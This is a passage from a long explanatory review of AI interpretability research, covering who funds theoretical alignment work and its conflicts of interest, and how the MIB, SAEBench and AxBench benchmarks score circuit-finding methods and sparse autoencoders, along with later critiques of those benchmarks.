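OpenAI has given the clearest public account of how a company divides this work. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that frontier labs are well placed to do research that requires frontier models and a lot of compute, and that OpenAI concentrates on scalable methods closely tied to building and releasing models. OpenAI wants independent researchers to explore conceptual, theoretical and "blue-sky" ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans, and it says that labs have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful research. Google DeepMind similarly says that it prefers interpretability projects it can test on today's models.

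Those are documented reasons for leaving theory in general to others, but neither company mentions SLT. The three frontier labs don't appear to have explained publicly why they haven't funded it, so any more specific explanation is inference.

The companies probably knew about the work, since Timaeus had given talks at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI by February 2024. Cost is also unlikely to have deterred them, because the funding shortfall in 2024 was about $590,000, a trivial sum for a frontier lab. The shortfall also makes it hard to argue that philanthropists had crowded the companies out, at least at that stage, because it left plenty of room for another funder.

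More plausibly, research managers shared Gleave's doubts. In 2024 Timaeus had little experience estimating the local learning coefficient on language models with more than millions of parameters, and a manager could reasonably have waited to see whether the method worked on larger ones. Or perhaps nobody asked companies for money, since the funding applications that Timaeus has described went to philanthropic funders. An interested lab might also prefer to hire a few of the researchers, gaining their expertise without paying for public research that its rivals could use.

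### OpenAI's money for the Alignment Project

OpenAI thinks outsiders should do more theory, and has supported this by committing $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that AISI created in July 2025. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the original backers, and Microsoft joined at the same time as OpenAI. The total reached £27 million, roughly a fifth of it from OpenAI.

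UK AISI selected the projects. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* says that AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. OpenAI says that its contribution didn't influence the process and only allowed the fund to support more projects that had already passed expert review. A company that wanted to steer outside research towards its own products would hardly give money on these terms.

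It is unclear whether any of the money went to SLT. AISI's announcement lists learning theory among the funded fields, but describes only three of the 60 projects, none of which is about SLT. In the closest one, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing Energy Conserving Descent, a training method whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. That would make it easier to predict which solution training will reach. They will also examine whether the method can steer training towards complex, aligned solutions instead of simpler, misaligned ones. SLT researchers want to make the same kind of prediction, but for ordinary training methods, which don't have such a distribution.

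AISI has paid for SLT research at Timaeus, including a 2025 paper that connects SLT with how far a model can be compressed. But their partnership began before the Alignment Project existed, so this funding isn't evidence that OpenAI's money reached SLT. Even if some of it did, the companies' share would be small. OpenAI's whole contribution to the project, which is spread over fields from economics to cryptography, is less than a twentieth of what Coefficient Giving has promised to Resolution.

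### Donors who own AI shares

Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. Most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away came from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Facebook's parent company, Meta, now develops AI. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic in 2021. Austin Chen of Manifund suspects that the wealth of both men depends heavily on AI (Chen, 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*).

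The ties will probably get closer. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued these pledges at about $37.8 billion in total in early 2026, and Anthropic has since gone public. Smith expects Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for new AI wealth. Resolution mentions the foundation and Anthropic's share sale as possible sources of funding for the field. The ties are also personal, since Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. Transformer, which reports these links, gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving.

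Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". To protect its independence, Coefficient Giving will give any shares it receives from future investments in AI or biosecurity companies to a malaria charity, so that neither it nor Good Ventures keeps a stake in the companies it funds (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). But this rule doesn't cover shares that its donors already own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, goes further and refuses money from AI companies and their executives.

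A donor with Anthropic shares has no obvious reason to dislike SLT. If the theory works, it could help companies train better-behaved models, which would be good for the shares. The conflict of interest is much stronger over Resolution's promise to speak out loudly if alignment turns out to be hard, since a convincing warning could lead to regulation or a pause. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of denying her group money because it serves Anthropic's interests. Whether or not she is right, a funder could influence an organisation's public statements without interfering with its mathematics.

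Share prices could also affect the research directly. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI companies is coming to depend on their market value. Chen asked several people with relevant knowledge how likely the frontier labs were to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. One thought the chance was "not that low". Another suggested that such a fall might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. That could be true of urgent work on the next generation of models, but a slow theoretical programme would still need to pay its staff, and several of its most likely donors would have become poorer.

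## MIB, a benchmark for locating mechanisms

Researchers and funders disagree about the value of singular learning theory, but hardly anyone disputes that interpretability methods need better tests. Such tests are hard to build because nobody knows the true mechanism inside an ordinary trained model. A developer can grade an image classifier by comparing its labels with the correct ones, but if two interpretability methods attribute the same behaviour to different attention heads, there is no list of correct heads to check them against.

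### Networks with a known mechanism

One solution is to plant something in a network and see whether a method finds it. In 2023 Casper and colleagues trained an image classifier to give wrong labels when a picture contained certain triggers, then tested whether interpretability tools helped people identify the triggers. The test has a clear right answer, but only about what sets off the behaviour, so a tool could pass without revealing how the network computes anything.

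Tracr, which DeepMind researchers released the same year, also provides a known mechanism. A researcher writes a short program, such as one that sorts a list, and Tracr converts it into the parameters of a transformer. The researcher therefore knows which component performs each step. But the resulting network is much tidier than networks produced by training.

*InterpBench* (2024) is a compromise between the two. It trained a set of small transformers in a way that forced their internal computation to follow a chosen circuit. The work was part of a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund and AI Safety Support provided grants, and FAR.AI donated the compute.

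### MIB's tasks and models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, in *MIB*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, wanted to compare methods on ordinary models too. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find where a model represents a particular variable. It has four tasks:

- Indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Paul went to the shop, Paul gave a drink to" with "Anna"
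- Addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits
- Multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, which the prompt has already stated
- ARC, a set of school science questions with four options, divided into easy and challenging ones

Mueller and colleagues chose the last two tasks because, unlike the first two, they had not been studied extensively. The variable track also uses RAVEL, a dataset about the country, continent and language of cities.

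Four of the five models are ordinary language models: OpenAI's GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Google's Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Meta's Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The fifth, used only in the circuit track, is an InterpBench model with a known circuit.

Entrants upload their results to a public leaderboard, which scores them on hidden test data. BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task*, the web page for a 2025 competition based on MIB, limits entrants to two submissions a week. The limit makes it harder to tune a method to the hidden data by trial and error.

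### Scoring a circuit as it grows

Every test input has a counterfactual partner. For the sentence above, the partner might have Anna giving the drink, so that the right answer is "Paul". To test whether a circuit is sufficient, MIB runs the model on the original sentence but replaces the activations outside the circuit with those from the partner. If it is, the model should still answer "Anna".

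Let $m$ be the model's raw score for "Anna" minus its raw score for "Paul". The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(N)$ comes from the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ from a run with everything patched. Suppose these are 4 and −4. A circuit that leaves the model undecided has $m = 0$, so its faithfulness is $4/8 = 0.5$. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1. It can also score more than 1, by leaving out components that work against the right answer.

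A single circuit is weak evidence about the method that found it, because a large enough circuit will always work. MIB therefore tests each method at nine circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the model's connections, and plots faithfulness against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and lower is better.

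Here is a simplified example with two methods and fewer sizes.

| Share of connections kept | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.175 | 0.625 |

For A, the area under the curve is $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.9$. B's medium-sized circuit is far more confident than the full model, which gives B the better CPR and the worse CMD. Mueller and colleagues kept both measures because people mean two things by a circuit. CPR suits a search for the components that make the model good at a task, while CMD suits an attempt to explain what the model does, including its failures.

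Even a perfect CMD would not guarantee that a circuit explains the model's failures, because faithfulness is calculated from averages. A circuit could match the model's average preference while getting different questions wrong. This could happen on the harder ARC questions, where *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama gets 122 of the 586 questions in the public test set wrong.

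### Which methods find circuits best

The obvious way to find a circuit is to patch each connection in turn and see how much the answer changes, but this requires at least one run of the model per connection. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

$$\text{effect} \approx (h - h')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h},$$

where $h$ is an activation on the original input and $h'$ its value on the partner. This is only accurate if $m$ responds to $h$ in a straight line. Suppose $m$ rises with $h$ up to 1 and is flat beyond that, and that $h = 3$ and $h' = 0$. The gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, even though patching would wipe out the whole rise. A version with integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

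*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for these methods on the hidden test data. EAP is attribution patching applied to connections, and EAP-IG adds integrated gradients, computed here between the two inputs' embeddings. The first four columns of numbers show CMD, so lower is better.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Colour questions, Llama | ARC challenge, Llama | Known circuit (higher is better) |
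| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| EAP, patching with averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| EAP, patching with the partner | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, patching with the partner | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

Mueller and colleagues concluded that integrated gradients usually help, although plain EAP had the better CMD on Llama's multiple-choice questions. They also concluded that circuits made of connections do better than circuits made of whole components, and that replacing activations with those from a partner input works better than replacing them with averages. A method that uses gradient descent to learn which connections to keep also did well.

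The last column raises a more awkward problem, which is that a better CMD may not mean a more accurate circuit. The column gives the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the InterpBench model's true circuit above one from outside it, so random ranking would give 0.5. EAP with averages did better here than either method that used the partner, although its CMD on GPT-2 was about ten times worse. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) points out that finding candidate circuits is of limited use unless the score can be used to pick out the better one. One artificial model is weak evidence that CMD fails this test, but it is the only model in MIB on which this can be checked.

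### Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

The variable track starts from a simple description of how a model might solve a task. To compute $27 + 15$, a person adds 7 and 5, carries 1, and gets 42, so the researcher's description includes a carry variable. A method then has to find where the language model represents that variable, if it does.

An interchange intervention tests the answer. It uses a second sum that needs no carry, such as $31 + 42$. In the description, replacing the carry in $27 + 15$ with the carry from $31 + 42$ changes the result from 42 to 32. The researcher then runs the language model on $27 + 15$, but sets the proposed carry feature to its value from $31 + 42$. The test succeeds if the model outputs 32. The score is the percentage of pairs for which the model gives the expected output.

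Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns where to intervene. It looks for a few directions in the activations, which form the columns of a matrix $Q$, and swaps only the part of the activations that lies along them:

$$\tilde h = h_b + QQ^\top (h_c - h_b).$$

Here $h_b$ comes from the first sum and $h_c$ from the second. Training adjusts $Q$ so that the model gives the expected outputs as often as possible. DAS is a supervised method because a person supplies both the variable and the expected outputs.

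MIB compares other kinds of feature by learning a mask that selects which ones to swap. The features can be single neurons (here meaning the entries of the activation vector) or sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. The baseline swaps the whole vector. Arad and colleagues report these average scores across layers, in per cent.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
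| Continent of a city, Gemma | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Country of a city, Llama | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Carry, Gemma | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |
| Carry, Llama | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Position of the right option, Gemma | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Answer letter, Gemma | 95 | 84 | 73 | 61 |

DAS usually did best, and SAE features did no better than neurons. SAEs occasionally scored a point higher than neurons at the best layer, such as 72 to 71 on a city's continent in Gemma. Differences this small mean little, since results varied by about 0.9 points either way when *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) repeated one of MIB's measurements three times for a new method.

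The comparison with neurons is damaging to SAEs because both sets of features went through the same selection procedure, and training an SAE takes a lot of extra compute. Losing to DAS is less surprising, since DAS is trained on the correct answers and can use any direction. This track also doesn't test the main attraction of SAEs, that they need no labels. SAEBench, a benchmark made for SAEs, and AxBench, which compares them with other ways to steer models and detect concepts, cover more of their possible uses.

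The scores also depend heavily on the choice of layer. Swapping the whole vector at the best layer controlled Gemma's answer letter 100 per cent of the time, presumably because the vector at that layer contained little else that affected the output. A high score at the best layer can therefore be very weak evidence that a method isolates a variable well.

### The 2025 competition

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a shared task in 2025, and four teams entered ten methods. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes combinations of existing circuit methods, the best of which raised the CPR for Qwen on the IOI task from 1.63 to 1.88. That method had scores for only three of the eleven pairs of task and model, all on the two smallest models. Arad and colleagues note that limits on memory or access to hardware could explain the gaps in the results.

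A second team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign from one sample of the data to another. Its circuits had a CMD of 0.01 to 0.08 in eight of the nine combinations it entered. In the ninth, Llama on the colour questions, the CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. CMD is already near zero on IOI and arithmetic, so those tasks leave little room to show that a new method is better.

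The only entries in the variable track were two methods from one team, which added nonlinear steps to DAS. On Llama, these steps raised the average score for a city's continent from 75 to about 84, and for its country from 58 to 70. But Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more checks before anyone concludes that the model uses the variable. It is mildly reassuring that one of the methods was much simpler than the other and did about as well on cities.

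### A leaderboard record and what it measures

New methods continued to appear in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that RelP was the best attribution method on MIB. RelP replaces a model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when calculating gradients. *Circuit Fingerprints* found that a different approach performed about as well as EAP on MIB's two main measures.

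*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) brought the largest jump in September. Its method, MAttr, scores each component and improves the scores by gradient descent. At every step it picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the top-scoring components, patches the rest, and adjusts the scores so that the model stays closer to its original answer. One training run therefore yields good circuits of every size. MAttr ranked first on the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

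CPR's flaw is that it rewards circuits for favouring the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Without such circuits a method could score at most 1, so they account for at least 4.6 of MAttr's 5.6. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also criticize CPR for giving half its weight to circuits containing more than half the model, where even a random ranking adds about 0.25 to its score. Their alternative measures how often the circuit still favours the right answer, and gives small circuits more weight. On that measure MAttr either led or came close behind integrated gradients, depending on the type of component.

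In October, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) raised a different objection in *Slaying the Hydra*, that faithfulness tests whether a circuit is sufficient but not whether the model needs it. GPT-2 has backup heads for IOI that take over when the main ones fail, so knocking out only the main heads does little damage. They measured an effect of 0.14 for the main heads and 0.74 for the backups. When they held other components fixed so that these couldn't compensate, the effects were 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

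Their method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets of components matter together. On MIB's public test data, one run without tuning found circuits that beat MAttr's on CMD, on how much damage removing the circuit did, and on how far that damage was confined to the task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues devised the last two measures, but CMD is part of MIB. So the leaderboard's top method by CPR is not the best by CMD, the measure that Mueller and colleagues recommend for explaining a model.

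### Other limits

MIB uses the same partner inputs and scoring code for everyone, which makes scores comparable, but those choices could still be wrong. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that different ways of patching and scoring find different parts of the well-studied IOI circuit, and that none finds all of it.

*PLOT* (2026) identifies a similar weakness in the variable track, which mixes pairs that should change the variable with pairs that should leave it unchanged. If 70 per cent of the pairs were meant to leave it unchanged, a method that failed to find the variable and changed nothing would score 70 per cent. *PLOT* reports results for the two kinds of pair separately.

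*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) also raises some doubt about DAS. It re-examined CausalGym, an earlier benchmark where DAS typically scored two to three times as high as swapping the model's entire state. When CausalGym subtracted the score on a control task with arbitrary labels, DAS had no advantage over the full swap in seven of nine model sizes. MIB measures accuracy instead of the size of an effect, so its scores can't exceed 100 per cent in this way. DAS can also legitimately beat a full swap in MIB, because the full swap changes variables that should stay the same.

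The tasks are simple and the largest model has 8 billion parameters. Mueller and colleagues answer that they chose tasks of varied difficulty and models of varied ability. They included only combinations in which the model got at least 75 per cent right, since a model that can't do a task may have no mechanism for it. This is a sensible start, but it leaves open whether a method that scores best on MIB would help with a frontier model that writes software for hours.

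### Who built MIB and who uses it

MIB's 23 authors listed affiliations including Northeastern, the Technion, Stanford, MIT and other universities, the nonprofit Ai2, and a small research group called Pr(Ai)²R. Two were independent, and none listed a frontier lab. Four of the 23 also helped organise the shared task, whose funders included Coefficient Giving, the European Union, the Azrieli Foundation and Google. Coefficient Giving also helped fund MAttr at Stanford. Google is the parent company of a frontier lab, so such a company paid for some of this work, though not necessarily much of it.

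Most users also come from outside the AI companies. University teams entered the shared task, and one of them included four of MIB's own authors. MAttr came from Stanford, RelP from Transluce and Stanford, and JuntaLearner mainly from the nonprofit Basis Research Institute and the University of Massachusetts. It is unclear whether Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI have tried their own methods on MIB. The code and much of the data are public, so they could test them without telling anyone. They may have little use for MIB, because the leaderboard only accepts results for a few open models, and a lab would have to adapt any tools it built for its own models.

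## SAEBench and AxBench, two tests of sparse autoencoders

SAEBench and AxBench, two benchmarks from the same 2025 conference as MIB, test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on more of their intended uses, such as discovering concepts without labels and steering models.

### Why reconstruction and sparsity can mislead

Researchers usually compare SAEs by reconstruction error, which measures how closely the SAE rebuilds the model's activations, and L0, the average number of features active at once. If two SAEs have the same L0, the one with lower reconstruction error counts as better. SAEs are trained to optimize much the same two things, so these scores mostly measure how well training went.

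*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of how an SAE can score well on reconstruction and sparsity without helping anyone understand the model. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could assign a separate feature to every activation vector it receives. It would have perfect reconstruction and an L0 of 1, but its dictionary would only be a list of the model's states.

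Feature absorption is a more realistic problem. Suppose a model represents a pig as $m + p$, where $m$ is a "mammal" direction and $p$ a "pig" direction, both of length 1 and at right angles. An SAE with one feature for each direction activates both at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty (the sum of the strengths) is 2. But the SAE could instead learn a pig feature that points along

$$\frac{m+p}{\sqrt{2}}$$

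and activate it alone, at strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The reconstruction is identical, L0 falls from 2 to 1 and the penalty falls by 29 per cent. The mammal feature now means "mammals except pigs". Both of the usual scores are as good as before or better, yet anyone who relies on the mammal feature will miss the pigs.

The gaps can be arbitrary. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that might activate on 95 per cent of such words and inexplicably miss the rest. A person who read only the examples that activate it most strongly would not notice the gaps.

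### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with dictionaries of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. They used two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, and scored the SAEs on eight metrics:

- Loss recovered: how well the model still predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction
- Automated interpretability: whether a language model can describe a feature well enough to predict which texts activate it
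- Sparse probing: whether one feature, or a few, are enough to detect a concept
- Feature absorption
- RAVEL: whether swapping features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still believes that Parisians speak French
- Unlearning: whether suppressing features removes hazardous biology knowledge and spares other knowledge
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR)
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)

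In sparse probing, the researcher looks for a French detector by comparing each feature's average activity on French texts and on other texts. The researcher keeps the feature with the largest difference and trains a classifier on that feature's activity alone. If the classifier is accurate, the SAE has captured "French" in a single feature without being trained to look for it. SAEBench has 35 such tasks, covering languages, programming languages, professions, product reviews and news topics. Classifiers trained on single entries of the raw activation vector had an accuracy of about 0.65, and every SAE did significantly better. But the SAEs' scores were too close together for the metric to distinguish them well.

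The team measured absorption using the first letters of words, because the correct letter is never in doubt. An ordinary linear probe finds the direction for "starts with S" in the activations. For each S word, the team then calculated how much of that direction came from the SAE's main S features and how much from other features. If the main features supply 1 unit and the others supply 3, the absorption score for that word is 3/4, or 0.75.

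The last two metrics were new. SCR starts with a classifier meant to recognise professions but trained on biased data, in which, for example, all the doctors are men. The researcher deletes the few SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much the classifier improves at recognising professions. TPP uses a separate probe for each profession. Deleting the features for "nurse" should make the nurse probe less accurate without affecting the others.

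### How the ranking changed

At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs had the best reconstruction, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and the original ReLU design. Matryoshka SAEs ranked only fifth, but in the usual range of L0 they came first on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues put the Matryoshka advantage on absorption and SCR at 30 to 40 per cent.

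A Matryoshka SAE nests its dictionaries like Russian dolls. Each group of features contains the smaller groups and has to reconstruct the activations on its own. The smallest group has no room for a pig feature, so its mammal feature has to cover pigs too. This makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate but removes much of the incentive for absorption.

In every design, larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and automated interpretability but worsened absorption, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. A researcher who relied on the usual scores would therefore choose a larger dictionary and a design other than Matryoshka, and might end up with features that are worse for detecting concepts.

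The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs often disappeared at an L0 above 200. On Pythia-160M, they showed no SCR advantage, perhaps because such a small model barely represents professions and demographics. Two of the people behind the benchmark, Karvonen and Neel Nanda, also helped develop Matryoshka SAEs, so they had a stake in the result. The team released the code and the SAEs, so anyone can check it.

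SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with each other. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that methods that don't use SAEs do better on several of its tasks, but they kept those tasks for variety. The benchmark is therefore more useful to someone who has already decided to use an SAE than to someone who is still deciding.

### AxBench's comparison with simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs directly with other methods. It tested two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using SAEs from Gemma Scope, a large collection that Google DeepMind trained and released. It took 500 concepts per layer from the labels of the SAEs' own features, and a language model wrote texts with and without each concept. Using these labels helped the SAEs, since every concept had a feature that supposedly matched it. But a language model had also written the labels, and a wrong label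 counted against the SAE.

In the detection test, each method scores texts for the presence of a concept. A method's result is the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering test, the model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working in the concept, for example by bringing baseball into a reply about something else. A language model rates the reply from 0 to 2 on the concept ($c$), on following the instruction ($i$) and on fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

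$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

or zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. Steering too hard is an easy way to get a zero, because the model starts repeating "baseball" and stops making sense.

| Method | Detection, average | Steering, Gemma-2-9B layer 20 | Steering, Gemma-2-9B layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.93 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | – | 0.777 | 0.764 |
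| LoRA (fine-tuning) | – | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.94 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.70 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.92 | 0.186 | 0.143 |

Difference in means is the averaging method from the French steering example. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced alongside the benchmark, learns a single direction for both detection and steering. Both methods need labelled examples of each concept.

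Prompting scored five to eight times as high as SAEs at steering the 9-billion-parameter model. Difference in means beat SAEs by much less, scoring 0.158 to their 0.140 in the later layer. Linear probes, another simple baseline, were excellent detectors but steered worse than SAEs. So for steering, the paper's subtitle, *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*, is true of prompting but of only some of the methods that alter activations.

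The last row shows that bad labels explain most of the SAEs' failure at detection. When the team used labelled texts to choose the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.70 to 0.92. Steering performance hardly changed, so a feature can be good for detecting a concept without being good for producing it.

SAEs are also far more expensive than most of these methods. Difference in means, for example, needs little more than a set of examples and an average. Christopher Potts, a member of the AxBench team, estimates that retraining the Gemma Scope SAEs would cost over $200,000 in compute alone. His estimate appears in the notes to *Methodological disaster zone*, his 2026 rap about rival interpretability methods.

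### Choosing better features

SAE researchers replied that AxBench had used the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to something in the text, from output features, which affect what the model writes next. One feature in Gemma-2-2B responded strongly to words such as "primary". Amplifying it a little did nothing useful, and amplifying it a lot made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying a feature for hair by the right amount produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

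To tell the two apart, they first find the 20 words or word pieces that a feature's direction most promotes. They then amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and calculate

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,$$

where $r$ and $p$ are the rank and probability of the highest-ranked of those words, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the rise in this quantity. It takes one run of the model per feature and no labelled examples. Features with a high output score rarely respond strongly to the same words in the input, and they tend to be in later layers.

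When Arad and colleagues kept only the features with an output score of at least 0.1, the steering score on AxBench's concepts was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. The score at layer 20 is 87 per cent of ReFT-r1's, and the score at layer 31 is higher than ReFT-r1's. They describe the gain over AxBench's figures as two- to threefold.

However, much of that gain didn't come from the filter. When they repeated AxBench's test with no filter, they got 0.293 and 0.387, well above the original 0.191 and 0.140. They suggest that they may have drawn different instructions, or that the language model's ratings are unstable. At layer 31 the filter added only about a fifth. The filter also discards the concepts whose features fail, whereas ReFT-r1's score covers all the concepts, so the comparison favors SAEs. A user who wants to steer towards a discarded concept still needs another method.

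Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blamed SAEs' poor AxBench scores on the features' labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and matched SAE features to the tags users had given the posts, such as "baseball". They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all. On several sites, the features they selected steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as a prompt. A random sample of features with their official labels scored about as badly as in AxBench, so the improvement probably came from the new selection and labels.

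This fix needs labelled data, which removes part of the appeal of SAEs. The new labels were also easier, and prompting improved with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen note that prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions, and they call steering with features "controlled damage" to the model. They think steering is more useful for checking what a feature represents. If amplifying a supposed baseball feature makes the model write about baseball, the label is probably right. That is a fair defence of SAEs as research tools, but it gives a company little reason to use them to control a product.

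They also doubt the automatic ratings. Some replies plainly matched the concept but scored zero for it. A small trial with Danish students found that people generally gave higher scores than the automatic rater on some of the ratings, but it found no clear bias towards one steering method.

Later researchers have tried other ways to choose features. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selects them by how they change the model's confidence in its next word, which raised steering scores on all three models tested, most on the smallest. *From Input to Output* (2026) has a language model judge each feature from descriptions of what activates it and what it does to the output. On 500 of AxBench's concepts in Gemma-2-2B, this method did 23.2 per cent better than no filter and 30.5 per cent better than the output score, averaged over different shares of concepts kept, which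 implies that the output score did about 6 per cent worse than no filter. Arad and colleagues had tested the larger Gemma model, so their result may still hold there, but the output score needs more testing before anyone relies on it.

### The 2026 audit

SAEBench has become the standard way to compare SAEs, so errors in its metrics could misdirect a good deal of research. David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, tested it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He audited five of the original metrics (leaving out loss recovered, unlearning and absorption) and a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

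The first test measured the noise in a metric's scores. Chanin scored the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds, so any variation came from the metric. He then used the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single run of each to separate them with 95 per cent confidence. The required gap is about $3.93s$.

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
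| --- | --- | --- |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Newer sparse probing, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Original sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 features, one SAE would have to score almost twice as high as the other for the difference to be meaningful. The better metrics are precise enough for most comparisons, if noise between runs is the only concern.

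Chanin trained four quite different SAEs and scored them at 28 points during training. Scores on a good metric should improve as an SAE learns. With 500 features deleted, SCR and TPP scores got worse during training. SCR scores also declined for two of the four SAEs at the metric's standard setting of 10 features.

He then trained four similar Matryoshka variants, three times each. Only seven of the 34 scores showed a difference between the variants that he could confidently distinguish from chance, and four of those were the old reconstruction scores. On several others, including SCR with 5 or 10 features, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. The reconstruction scores are evidently the most consistent ones available, but the unlimited dictionary shows that a consistent score can still measure the wrong thing.

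The third test therefore needed ground truth. Chanin used *SynthSAEBench*, a tool he had built with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, which generates artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions:

$$x = \sum_i c_i d_i + b.$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction, $c_i$ its strength (usually zero) and $b$ a constant. Some features form hierarchies, so "pig" can be present only if "mammal" is. The SAE is trained only on $x$. Afterwards, the researcher can score its true quality as the average similarity between each learned direction and the true direction that best matches it. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs this way and checked whether the metrics ranked them in order of true quality.

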